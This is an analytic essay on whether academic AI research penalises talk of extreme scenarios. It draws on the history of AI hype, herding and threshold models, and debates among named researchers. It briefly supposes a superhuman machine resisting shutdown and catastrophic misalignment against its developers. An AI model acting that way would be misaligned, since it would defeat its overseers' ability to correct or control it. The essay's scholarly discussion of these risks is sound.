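# Why academic AI research penalises discussion of extreme scenarios, and whether this distorts what gets studied

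## What the norm is and where it came from

Artificial intelligence (AI) research is the part of computer science that tries to build machines that can do tasks requiring intelligence in people. Since the field began in the 1950s, some researchers have expected such machines to equal or surpass humans, with enormous consequences, good or bad. Many AI researchers say that taking those consequences seriously has hurt, or would hurt, their standing among academic peers. Others reply that researchers in the field simply doubt the predictions, and have reason to.

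*Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025), a conference paper that critically surveys speculation about advanced AI, contains a clear example of the kind of remark at issue. Grba wrote that ideas such as machine superintelligence serve as "devices for entertaining infantile fantasies of omnipotence and immortality". He counted "intellectual charlatanism" among the influences on the subject and called psychological maturity "chronically iffy" among computer scientists and people in the technology industry.

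Much of the same paper is ordinary argument. Grba doubts that human thought is a computation that a machine could reproduce. He also objects that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to spread worry about the subject, describes how an already superintelligent program might take over the world but never explains how it would become superintelligent. In the first case Grba is disputing a claim, and in the second he is demanding better evidence. Science needs both kinds of criticism, and neither has to lower anyone's reputation. Attributing a belief to infantile fantasy, however, invites the reader to think less of whoever holds it, and only this kind of response is the penalty in question here. Grba is an artist and scholar who was addressing a conference on computation and aesthetics, so his paper is poor evidence of how often AI researchers treat one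 another this way. It does illustrate a problem with most of the evidence, which is that the same few pages can contain both a fair objection and a slight, and the researcher being criticised may not distinguish between them.

### The terms

An extreme scenario is a possible future in which AI causes a global catastrophe or changes society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. AI that changes society this much is called transformative AI, regardless of how it works or whether it resembles a mind. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, though definitions vary a good deal. Some writers require only that a system solve different problems without training on data from each domain, which is a much weaker requirement.

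An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems build better AI systems at an increasing rate. The statistician I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Alan Turing, gave the classic argument for it in 1965, and Nilsson's history of the field (2010) reprints it. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first step follows from Good's definition, but the argument doesn't establish how large each improvement would be or how long it would take, and whether there would be an explosion depends on both.

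An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Grba criticises the second part of this definition. Grba objects that Bostrom's 2002 version counts any failure to reach technological maturity as an existential failure, and so puts a nuclear holocaust in the same class as a sustainable and fair society that merely stops advancing technologically. Someone can accept this objection and still think extinction is worth studying.

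A field norm is an unwritten rule that members of a research community enforce by approval and disapproval. A status cost is the reputation, publications, funding or jobs a researcher loses by breaking such a rule. The norm at issue would be a rule against AI researchers discussing extreme scenarios as real possibilities, at least in professional settings.

### Promises, and what came of them

The founders of AI often made claims that would have broken this norm. In a 1957 talk quoted by Nilsson, Herbert Simon, who with Allen Newell built some of the first AI programs, said that machines existed that could think, learn and create, and that "in a visible future" they would handle the whole range of problems to which people had applied their minds. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1961 that intelligent problem-solving machines would strongly influence, and "quite possibly" dominate, an approaching era.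 In 1967 he predicted that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. Mitchell (2023), in *How do we know how smart AI systems are?*, takes a generation to be about thirty years and concludes that Minsky was clearly too optimistic. Simon's prediction is harder to judge because he gave no year, although his audience probably didn't think he meant the next century.

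Promises of this sort continued on a smaller scale. At the 1984 convention of the AAAI, the field's main American society (now the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence), Roger Schank of Yale recalled that ten years earlier a colleague, Eugene Charniak, had kept telling him he was promising too much. Schank had answered that he thought he could do it all in ten years. "It's been ten years," he told the audience. "I haven't done them."

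He was speaking on a panel about whether the field was heading for disaster, published as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985). Drew McDermott, also of Yale, opened it by describing a worst case that some people already called the "AI Winter". Government programmes would fail, companies would lose interest, money for anything connected with AI would dry up, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. He did not think this likely, but he wanted the field to prevent it "by disciplining ourselves and educating the public", which is a plain call for a field norm. Ron Ohlander of DARPA, the US defence research agency, saw few "wild-eyed people" in government with expectations beyond the state of the art, and he thought the funding would probably continue.

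Nilsson, drawing on the historian Alex Roland, reports that DARPA's budget for basic AI and a related programme, Strategic Computing, fell by about a third between 1987 and 1989, from $47 million to $31 million. AAAI membership declined through the late 1980s and had settled at between 4,000 and 5,000 by 1996. Several AI companies closed, and some of the larger computer firms ended their AI research. Nilsson partly blames researchers, who had a motive to exaggerate. He also points out that the AI winter was temporary and uneven, as Carnegie Mellon's DARPA money for speech understanding and autonomous vehicles went up. Still, researchers who lived through those years had seen some colleagues' large claims lead to the cancellation of other colleagues' projects, and Nilsson lost a project of his own in 1987.

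McDermott wanted to restrain promises about what AI could do. Warnings about AI were a different matter in 1984, and one of his panelists asked for more of them. M. Mitchell Waldrop, a journalist at *Science*, told the meeting that the public's fears were as strong as its hopes, and urged researchers to "get out in front of this Frankenstein issue". He had in mind surveillance, lost jobs and computers as instruments of control, not extinction. But he added that he was not advocating that people run around crying "chicken little". A warning about a very capable machine depends on the premise that such a machine could exist, so an audience that has learnt to distrust that premise will tend to distrust the warning too.

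A researcher can have low expectations of current AI systems and still discuss extreme scenarios, as Jacob Schwartz did. Schwartz, a mathematician and computer scientist, directed DARPA's computing office from 1987 to 1989 and presided over some of the cuts. He thought AI had achieved only very limited successes in particular areas, each followed by failure to reach the broader goal. Yet Nilsson also quotes him writing in 1987 that, if artificial intelligences were possible at all, there was little reason to doubt that early successes could lead swiftly to superintelligences, and with them to "a new economics, a new sociology, and a new history". He went on to imagine dictators who ruled through robot armies.

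### The retreat to narrow problems

After the winter the field's attention went elsewhere. Nilsson (1995), in *Eye on the Prize*, described a major shift away from programs with general problem-solving ability and toward what he called performance programs, highly specialised and competent in one area only. He thought the tide was about to turn back. For the next decade or so it mostly did not, if one goes by Wikipedia's *Artificial general intelligence*, as it stood in July 2022. According to that article, researchers in the 1990s had a reputation for vain promises, became reluctant to make predictions at all, and avoided the phrase "human level" for fear that others would label them "wild-eyed dreamer[s]". An encyclopedia entry is a secondary source and this is a broad generalisation. The label is a telling one all the same, since it describes a person. (Nilsson was unembarrassed by the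 charge. Dreams are a good thing, wrote Nilsson, in *Routes to the Summit*, because most expeditions begin with them.)

People outside AI helped to set the criteria for which AI work was respectable. *A somewhat open letter to Nils J. Nilsson*, one of the computer scientist Edsger W. Dijkstra's numbered manuscripts, grants that automatic theorem proving is "a respectable branch of AI", because the effort had been "non-trivial and honest" and a formal proof, once constructed, is undeniably solid. Dijkstra had little good to say about the rest of AI. By his standard, a result earns respect by being checkable, so a claim about machines that do not yet exist cannot qualify, however careful its author.

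Researchers with no fear of ridicule might also have retreated to narrow problems. According to the same Wikipedia article, these problems brought far greater commercial success because researchers could produce verifiable results. Schwartz had predicted that the areas of AI open to classical scientific and algorithmic techniques would progress faster than those with deeper problems and vaguer methods. Researchers can also overcorrect, and Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, accuses language researchers of playing down real successes in reaction to hype.

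### Insiders on the norm

Nilsson kept arguing for the old goal of human-level AI. The title of his 2005 article in *AI Magazine*, "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!", reads like the retort he expected from colleagues. In it he proposed an "employment test", which programs pass if they can do the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay. Progress is measured by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. The test satisfies the demand for measurable goals, and a machine that passed it in full would be transformative by almost any definition. Elsewhere, in a passage that Bostrom quotes in *Superintelligence*, Nilsson blamed "conservatism" for the field's focus on aids to human thought at the expense of human-level intelligence.

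Nilsson's history of the field is more guarded about the singularity, the supposed point at which superhuman machines make technological progress unimaginably fast. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had popularised the idea and dated the event to 2045. Nilsson remarks that some of Kurzweil's predictions seem "rather outlandish" and that the whole idea "has provoked much derision", then leaves readers to judge for themselves. He himself expected human-level AI, probably within the century, and declined to be more exact. He treated two colleagues, Pat Hayes and Ken Ford, differently. They rejected human-level AI as a goal because machines already beat people in many areas and the world is not short of human minds. Nilsson disagreed without penalising them for their view, and gave reasons, chiefly that employers will always want cheaper workers and that scientists will always want models of the brain.

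The most official statement came from the AAAI. In 2008 its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, commissioned a panel on the long-term future of AI, with Bart Selman of Cornell as his co-chair. The AAAI said part of the panel's task was to address "the myths and potential realities of anxieties about long-term futures". The AAAI's page for the *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including many of the best-known researchers of the time, such as Margaret Boden, Barbara Grosz, Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun. They talked for several months by email and telephone and met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California. The chairs chose the site partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the hazards of recombinant DNA.

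*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), an interim report by the panel's chairs, recorded "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. Some panelists wanted more research to define an intelligence explosion and distinguish its possible forms, which the chairs expected would improve understanding of how likely one was. The group also suggested telling people outside the field about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and returning attention to "actionable, shorter-term challenges". But if judging the likelihood required a definition and technical study, the panel had weak grounds for publicising it as low. The chairs gave no estimate, and the closest their report comes to a rationale is the observation that AI had progressed relatively gracefully, at a pace its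 own scientists openly found somewhat disappointing.

Horvitz and Selman attributed the radical views to lay people, futurists and science-fiction authors. That was only partly accurate. Good was a statistician, Schwartz had run DARPA's computing office, and Vernor Vinge, who predicted a singularity by 2030, was a mathematician and computer scientist as well as a novelist. Attributing an idea to outsiders is milder than calling it infantile, but young researchers can still learn from it that the idea doesn't belong in their field. Brundage, in *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, found that mischaracterisations of Bostrom's ideas abounded in the later reception of his book. This is a related problem, because people who have already dismissed a view have little reason to describe it accurately.

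On the other hand, the panel punished nobody, and the society did not drop the subject. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) traces that long-running project back to the panel. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides, Selman recalled that the risk warnings had come from outside AI and had seemed "too alarmist", but that five years later the sentiment had changed among a good fraction of AI researchers. He attributed the change mainly to machine perception finally beginning to work. If researchers changed their minds because the technology improved, their earlier dismissal looks more like honest doubt than taboo, though one person's recollections cannot rule out that some had worried earlier and kept quiet.

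As of 2026, extreme scenarios are discussed openly by the frontier labs (the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), by governments and, since 2023, by a number of prominent researchers. It is still unclear how much of the penalty remains in universities, where careers depend on peers' opinions.

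## Theory: why peers would penalise talk of extreme scenarios

A university researcher's career depends largely on other researchers, who review her papers and grant applications, write her references, and sit on the committees that hire and promote her. Their ordinary judgements could create a penalty for discussing extreme scenarios even if none of them wanted one.

### From the claim to the person

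The sociologist Robert Merton counted organised scepticism among the norms of science, meaning that scientists withhold belief from a claim until they have seen the evidence. This is fairly easy in most AI research. If a researcher says her program translates better than its rivals, a reviewer can ask for test scores, and other people can run the program. If she argues instead that a machine with superhuman abilities would resist being switched off, the reviewer can check her reasoning but can't test her conclusion, because no such machine exists. Even if he withholds belief, he still has to accept or reject the paper, and a hiring committee still has to choose a candidate.

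So the reviewer looks for other signs of quality, and some of the easiest to find concern the speaker, such as whether she resembles people whose similar claims turned out wrong. AI has had many such people, including Minsky, and a reviewer who remembers them has reason to find the next big claim less credible. This reasoning is sound up to a point, but resemblance is a crude measure that counts against people who warn about very capable machines as well as people who promise to build them.

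Another sociologist, Thomas Gieryn, used the term "boundary work" for how scientists separate science from non-science. They do much of this by applying labels. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) collected dozens that critics had used for worries about advanced AI or for the people who hold them, including "crypto-religious", "pseudoscientific" and "alchemists". Such labels place the speaker outside science, so critics can dismiss a claim without showing what is wrong with it. However, many of these critics were journalists, technologists or think-tank writers, so the list is poor evidence of how AI academics talk about one another.

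Researchers can also have a collective reason to discourage the subject. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, records an objection he calls "Keep it Quiet", which holds that public talk of AI risk may lose the field its funding, bring on regulation or start another AI winter. He adds that some senior researchers contacted him and his co-author with worries about how a paper on deliberately malevolent AI would affect the funding and development of AI research. A researcher who warns a junior colleague off the subject for this reason may think he is protecting his colleagues' jobs, but she will probably still hear it as a warning about her own.

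### The junior researcher's sum

A hypothetical example shows how little punishment is needed to deter a researcher. A junior researcher can choose a standard project, worth 10 to her, or a project on an extreme scenario, worth 14. These values include everything she cares about, such as how interesting and useful the work is. She believes the extreme-scenario project has a 40% chance of damaging her reputation, which would be a loss of 15. Its expected value is therefore 14 − (0.4 × 15) = 8, which is less than 10, so she chooses the standard project even though she would prefer the other if it didn't put her reputation at risk.

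She would keep the project if she put the chance of damage below about 27%, the break-even point, or if she had tenure and stood to lose only 5, which would make the project worth 12. The 40% is only her belief. If the real chance were 10%, the project would be worth 12.5 and she would be wrong to drop it, but she would never find out because she hadn't tried it. If her colleagues also drop such projects, she can't learn from their experience either, so fear of a penalty can persist after the people who imposed it have left.

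### Agreeing to look competent

Reviewers have reputations too. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that business managers may copy one another's investments and ignore their own private information because they worry about how the labour market will judge them. In the model, two managers decide in turn whether to invest, each with a private hint about whether the investment will pay. Able managers get informative hints and the others get noise, but no manager knows which kind he is. The market then judges each manager's ability from his choice and the investment's outcome.

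The same reasoning applies to opinions (the numbers here are again invented). Two researchers must say publicly, one after the other, whether extreme scenarios are far-fetched. Both start out 60% confident that they are. Each then studies the question and forms an impression that has a 70% chance of being correct. The first researcher's impression is that the scenarios are far-fetched, and he says so. The second researcher's impression is the opposite, but the two impressions are equally reliable, so they cancel out and she is again 60% confident that the scenarios are far-fetched. If colleagues will rate her by whether she proves right, she has a better chance of a good rating if she agrees with him. The audience then hears two sceptics, although the evidence they gathered was evenly split.

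Scharfstein and Stein thought their result required able managers to make correlated errors, so that a manager who failed alongside others could still seem able. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, proved that this correlation is necessary only in a special case. In the example above, that case occurs when both researchers start at exactly 50%, which leaves the second one indifferent between agreeing and dissenting. Herding can therefore arise more easily than the original paper suggested.

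The fit with AI is imperfect, because investors eventually see the profits and nobody will soon see how an extreme scenario turns out. This difference probably strengthens the pressure to agree. A dissenting manager with strong evidence can hope that events will prove him right. Without an outcome to judge by, a researcher's colleagues can only compare her answer with that of the man who spoke first. Suppose half of all researchers are able and form correct impressions 90% of the time, while the other half guess. Colleagues who took her answer as honest would then think her 59% likely to be able if she agreed with him and 36% if she disagreed. These figures don't depend on what she found, so she has a reason to agree however good her contrary evidence is. Shrewder colleagues would realise this and learn nothing from her agreement.

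Established researchers may be freer to discuss extreme scenarios. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding*, a study of stock analysts, contains a model in which people with a high reputation herd less because they trust their own information more and can better survive a bad outcome. According to the study, this prediction differs from earlier research, so senior AI researchers may not always speak more freely than junior ones.

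People also copy one another without thinking about their reputations. Hirshleifer and Teoh (2001), in *Herd Behavior and Cascading in Capital Markets*, distinguish sanctions against deviants from learning by watching what others do. A doctoral student who notices that nobody she admires works on extreme scenarios may sincerely conclude, without any pressure, that they looked into the subject and found little there. If enough people reason this way, they create an informational cascade, in which each newcomer follows the crowd whatever her own evidence suggests, and so adds nothing to what the crowd knows. A whole field's disbelief could then rest on the impressions of the few people who considered the question first. Hirshleifer and Teoh point out that a small public shock can overturn such a consensus.

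### How silence sustains itself

The economist Timur Kuran coined the term preference falsification for misrepresenting one's real wishes or opinions under social pressure. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) lists it among the explanations scholars have offered for why the Iranian revolution and the collapse of the Soviet Union were so surprising. If people hide their opposition, both observers and other opponents underestimate it.

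This mutual error is pluralistic ignorance, in which many people privately hold a view that each wrongly thinks the others reject. A researcher might worry about extreme scenarios but say nothing. Her colleagues take her silence for lack of interest, which makes speaking up seem riskier to them. They keep quiet too, and she reads their silence as disapproval. This explanation requires that many researchers privately share the worry. If most of them think the scenarios are nonsense, their silence accurately reflects their views. Only a survey that asks researchers about both their own opinions and their colleagues' could distinguish the two situations.

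Very small differences between people can change how many of them speak. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, defined a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does. At that point, the benefits of acting begin to outweigh the drawbacks for that person. Granovetter's main example was a riot, but he also discussed strikes, where he expected untenured teachers to have higher thresholds than tenured ones.

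Suppose ten researchers will each speak only after a certain number of others have, and their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The researcher with threshold 0 speaks first, which is enough for the one with threshold 1, and so on until all ten have spoken. If the threshold of 1 were 2 instead, the first researcher would still speak, but nobody would follow, because everyone else would be waiting for at least two speakers. The average threshold would rise only from 4.5 to 4.6, but the number of speakers would fall from ten to one.

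Granovetter's general rule is r(t + 1) = F[r(t)], where r(t) is the share of the group that has spoken by step t and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower. The process stops when the share that has spoken no longer changes. He concluded that it is hazardous to infer what individuals think from what a group does. An outsider would describe the first ten researchers as a worried field and the other ten as a complacent field with one eccentric member. The warning also applies to fields where many people speak, since someone with only a mild interest in the subject may join in once enough colleagues have made it safe.

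Granovetter assumed that people follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko let them err occasionally, speaking too early or staying quiet too long. They simulated groups of 100 in which the average person needed to see a quarter of the group act first. Only about a quarter of the groups reached nearly full participation when people followed their thresholds exactly, but all of them did when the error rate averaged about 3%. In the example of ten, a careless remark by either researcher with a threshold of 2 would be enough to get the rest talking. But simulated groups of ten stayed unpredictable even with errors, because errors have fewer chances to occur in a small group. If real researchers behave at all like this, silence could persist in a department or a programme committee after the wider field had begun to talk.

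Granovetter deliberately did not address where thresholds come from. A researcher who will speak only after eight others have spoken may be afraid, or she may find the subject dull and join in late out of politeness.

### Four explanations

Fear of a social penalty is one of four reasons why few academics might study extreme scenarios. The others are sincere disbelief, lack of usable methods, and lack of money or computing power. The junior researcher in the invented example would also drop her project if she thought extreme scenarios so unlikely that studying them was worth only 7 to her. She would do the same if she saw no more than an even chance of getting any result, since half of 14 is 7, or if raising the money for computers would take effort worth 6 to her. Her list of publications would look the same in every case.

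Yampolskiy's survey is the fullest classification of sceptics' own objections, sorting several dozen into six classes: priorities, technical matters, AI safety research, ethics, bias, and miscellaneous. Several correspond to the four explanations. "Too Far" and "Superintelligence is Impossible" express disbelief, and "AI Safety Can't be Done Today" is a complaint about methods. A list of objections left for future work also includes a fear of being penalised, namely that important AI researchers might get angry and retaliate. Yampolskiy gives no source for this objection and doesn't estimate how common any of the objections is.

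The classification's more serious fault is that it treats disbelief as something to correct. Yampolskiy divides the sceptics themselves into people without expertise, experts in the wrong field, professional sceptics, people who haven't read the literature, people who know only weak versions of the argument, and people with biases or conflicts of interest. The scheme has no category for a well-informed researcher who has read the best arguments and rejects them. Yampolskiy doubts that many such researchers exist, because he thinks a sharp mind can hardly study the best work and "remain unconvinced". On that assumption, informed disagreement could never count against his view.

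Yampolskiy is also inconsistent about consensus. He defines denial of AI risk partly as doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus, but when sceptics reply that most AI researchers are not worried, he answers that truth is not decided by vote. He cites a suggestion by Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, to "create reputation costs" for misinformation about superintelligence, and thinks the same methods would help to reduce scepticism, which would mean that sceptics lose status. He does call scepticism about future systems reasonable, since nobody can yet test them, credits early sceptics with improving AI research, and admits that he would gain if his own field flourished.

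A better test is to ask what each explanation would lead one to find.

| Explanation | Interviews | Surveys | Publication counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social penalty | Researchers describe projects they dropped or renamed, and say they felt freer after tenure | Private concern exceeds the concern people attribute to colleagues; anonymous answers differ from signed ones | Papers lag behind private opinion, avoid telltale words, and increase after prominent people speak out |
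| Sincere disbelief | Researchers give reasons for doubt and seem at ease discussing the subject | Probabilities are low even in anonymous answers, and people predict their colleagues' views fairly well | Papers increase after technical advances change minds |
| Lack of usable methods | Researchers call the subject important but cannot name a first experiment | Ratings of importance are high and ratings of tractability low | Papers cluster around new benchmarks or systems that people can test |
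| Lack of money or computing power | Researchers describe projects they would start if they had a grant or access to a large model | Interest is high, and people name resources as the main obstacle | Papers follow new funding, and come mostly from companies and rich groups |

Publication counts alone are the weakest evidence here, because all four explanations predict few papers and differ only in when the papers appear and who writes them. Interviews reveal more about motives, but people sometimes misjudge their own. A researcher whose weak paper failed can blame a taboo, and one who avoided the subject out of fear may sincerely remember finding it boring.

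The factors behind these explanations can also cause one another. Peers review grant applications, so a social penalty can lead to a shortage of money. Methods develop slowly in a subject that few people work on, and the lack of methods gives reviewers an honest reason to reject later papers. Cases where only one factor changes are therefore especially informative. If generous funding arrived and academics still stayed away, money was not the main obstacle. Informational cascades are harder to detect. A researcher who adopted her teachers' disbelief without weighing the evidence still holds it sincerely, so even an anonymous survey would count her among the sceptics.

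## Theory: when the penalty corrects hype and when it distorts research

A penalty for discussing extreme scenarios could help the field even if it is sometimes unfair. Communities often punish conduct that benefits one member but harms the others, and many of the promises early AI researchers made arguably did this.

### The case for the norm

Suppose a researcher can gain 5 units of grants and attention by promising a funder something she probably can't deliver. When the promise fails, the funder grows a little warier of everyone in AI, and each of her 100 colleagues loses 0.1, or 10 altogether. Her colleagues lose more than she gains. If overclaiming would also lose her more than 5 in reputation, she would keep quiet, and her colleagues would have prevented the damage without a formal rule. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how much harm a broken promise does, but some researchers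 who had promised nothing did lose projects in the AI winter.

Past failures also count in the norm's favour. Every forecast of human-level AI by 2000 was wrong. That doesn't refute a forecast for 2045, but it does suggest that people who make such forecasts tend to predict it too early.

More recent forecasters have sometimes predicted the technology better than its effects. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published a forecast of the years up to 2026. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists who doubt most extreme scenarios, call his technical predictions "eerily accurate" in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). They also report that he got the social effects broadly wrong, as he has conceded. Extreme scenarios are largely claims about effects on society, so a reviewer could reasonably trust a technical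 forecast and still doubt that the predicted catastrophe would follow.

Then there is the matter of attention. A field has only so many reviewers, conference slots and doctoral students, and an untestable argument can occupy clever people for decades without anyone settling it. (Some critics add that it distracts from the harms AI already causes, which is a separate claim and needs its own evidence.)

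Testability is an imperfect guide to worth, though, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves give a counterexample. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, points out that GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, which is poor evidence that it could practise law. They argue that the easier a task is to measure, the less it tends to resemble professional work, and that researchers who rely on such tests overestimate AI's practical effects. A norm that rewarded whatever was testable would let through a good deal of hype backed by test scores.

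### Probabilities without a method

Narayanan and Kapoor make their most detailed argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They write that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. The first is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but no past event resembles extinction by AI closely enough. The second is to calculate from a trusted model of how the event would come about. Astronomers combine these two methods to estimate the risk from asteroids, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will develop and how governments will manage it. The third is to rely on the forecaster's own judgement, which a sceptic might accept if the forecaster had a good record on other questions.

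These judgements differ widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, participants spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median expert forecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and another quarter said 0.25% or less.

A good forecasting record would not settle who was right either, because scoring can hardly detect a habit of exaggerating rare risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, one who always gives the true probability and one who does the same but never goes below 1%. If true probabilities fall evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only about one event in a hundred, and then by less than a percentage point. The logarithmic rule scores forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Under this rule, if ε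 is the 1% floor, their average scores differ by something on the order of ε². Chance shifts an average over N events by roughly √(0.1/N), so the difference is detectable only when N is around 1/ε⁴, or a hundred million forecasts. Under the Brier score, another common rule, detecting it takes about a trillion.

This is a strong argument against treating any particular figure as knowledge, but it supports the norm less than it seems to. Narayanan and Kapoor say they object to governments restricting people's freedom on the basis of existential risk forecasts, not to forecasting as an academic activity. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) accepts that precaution is sometimes warranted, but asks for a stronger justification because precaution restricts activity before anyone has shown harm. This reasoning doesn't apply to a doctoral thesis on extreme scenarios,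 because a thesis doesn't restrict anyone.

They also list reasons the forecasts might be too high, such as that worried people are more likely to take up forecasting, but set aside reasons they might be too low. They defend this by saying that the burden of proof is on whoever wants restrictions. That may be right for legislation, but a field deciding what to study has to consider errors in both directions. A penalty for admitting worry would be a reason to suspect that some stated probabilities are too low.

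Even calling a risk "speculative" justifies the norm less than it seems to. *AI as Normal Technology* applies the word above all to catastrophic misalignment, meaning disaster caused by an advanced system that acts against its developers' or users' intentions. Narayanan and Kapoor define a speculative risk as one whose true level might be zero, where further research could establish whether it is, so calling a risk speculative is a reason to study it. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 seemed to have a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 until astronomers took more measurements.

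Narayanan and Kapoor think the misalignment scenario is dubious, mainly because organisations would not trust a system with consequential decisions until it had handled smaller ones sensibly. Kokotajlo's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, objects in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* to putting speculative risks in a separate category and then giving them low priority. The two camps disagree less about research funding. Narayanan and Kapoor call compromise on it healthy, though they want more money for questions that matter if AI turns out to resemble earlier technologies.

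### The case against dismissal

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, made the best-known academic case against dismissing extreme scenarios in *Human Compatible* (2019). He recalls that in September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed hopes of getting power from atoms as moonshine, and that Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction within about a day. The story shows that an eminent expert can call something impossible shortly before someone thinks of a way to do it. It doesn't show how often this happens, because people rarely retell cases where an expert dismissed an idea and nothing came of it.

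Russell also argues that if astronomers saw a large asteroid heading for the Earth, people would not wait until it was close to start working on a response. Narayanan and Kapoor reply, in effect, that astronomers can calculate an asteroid's orbit. This is a fair objection to using the analogy to estimate probabilities, but Russell needs the analogy only to show that a distant danger can call for early work.

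Russell is more critical of the first report of the One Hundred Year Study, the project that grew out of the AAAI panel. The 2016 report said that superhuman robots were probably not even possible. Russell complained that it gave no argument for this, and he suspected a tribal reaction to perceived attacks on AI. His complaint is stronger than his suspicion, because neither side can refute a claim by guessing at the motives of the people who make it.

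Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, answered a long list of sceptical arguments in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024). His general reply is that when the stakes include extinction and there is a plausible argument for danger, sceptics need very strong evidence to conclude that there is nothing to worry about, and he finds that many of them offer only a feeling of certainty.

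Bengio argues that taking extreme AI risks seriously isn't Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss outweighs any probability however small, because the probabilities aren't tiny and the losses needn't be infinite. He cites a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction-level harm. He grants that nobody has a quantitative model behind such figures and that they can't drive policy alone, but he would trust them somewhat, as people trust economists' long-range forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor wouldn't, because respondents may share biases that averaging doesn't remove.

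Bengio's burden of proof has a weakness as a guide to research. People can describe a great many catastrophes, and a funder who needed very strong evidence to dismiss each one would soon run out of money. The funder has to rank them, which requires a rough judgement of how probable each one is. Bengio's better point is that most AI researchers, himself included, had not expected abilities like ChatGPT's for decades. This underestimate fits Bowman's complaint that some researchers had overcorrected for hype. Researchers who remember only the field's premature promises will miss such underestimates.

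Bengio's own history suggests caution about blaming a penalty for researchers' neglect of extreme risks. In a talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he said he had read books on AI safety and talked to people about it, but didn't take the arguments seriously until after ChatGPT appeared, when he began thinking about his children's future. He didn't say in the talk that fear of his colleagues had held him back, but he wrote in 2024 that people no longer systematically ridiculed extreme risks, which implies that they once had.

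The invented researcher with her worthless promise is also a poor model for someone who gives a warning, because her promise benefited her and harmed others. A researcher who correctly identifies a danger mostly benefits other people, so she may already have too little reason to speak, and the prospect of losing status gives her even less. But some warnings can bring money and fame, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that stating a high probability of doom has become a way to signal commitment in the AI safety community.

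### The norm as a filter

Much of this dispute is about how strictly to filter extreme claims. Suppose that 10 out of 100 such claims are sound, meaning that the evidence supports them as stated. A lenient community accepts 9 of the sound claims and 18 of the 90 unsound ones, so a third of the claims it accepts are sound. A strict community accepts 3 sound claims and, on average, 1.8 unsound ones, which raises the sound share to five-eighths. The strict community's journals would be more reliable, but it would have rejected seven of the ten sound claims.

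Suppose a sound claim has value v and an unsound one does harm c. Leniency then yields 9v − 18c and strictness yields 3v − 1.8c, so leniency is better when v is greater than 2.7c. This condition is easy to meet if a sound claim could help avert a catastrophe and an unsound one wastes a reviewer's afternoon, but it may not be if unsound claims bring on another AI winter.

The figure of 2.7 depends heavily on the guess that one claim in ten is sound. If p is the share of claims that are sound and the two filters stay the same, the threshold is 0.3 × (1 − p)/p. The benefit of a sound claim would have to be 14.7 times the harm of an unsound one if 2 claims in 100 were sound, but only 0.7 times if 30 in 100 were. Nobody has measured p, so two people who agree about the stakes can still disagree about the norm.

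Strict reviewers must also be able to tell sound claims from unsound ones. The strict community above accepts 30% of sound claims and 2% of unsound ones, which takes some skill. Reviewers who react to the topic and ignore the argument might accept 5% of all claims, or on average half a sound claim and 4.5 unsound ones. One accepted claim in ten would then be sound, the same share as before review. Reviewers can separate good arguments from bad by demanding better evidence, but not by joking about science fiction, because the joke applies equally to both.

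A penalty on people can make matters worse by changing which claims reviewers see. Careful researchers with careers to protect may have the most to lose. If half the sound claims are never submitted and all the unsound ones still are, the strict community accepts 1.5 sound claims and 1.8 unsound ones, and the sound share falls from 63% to 45%. The penalty would have the opposite effect if it mainly deterred people who hadn't thought their claims through. We can't tell from theory which group is more easily deterred.

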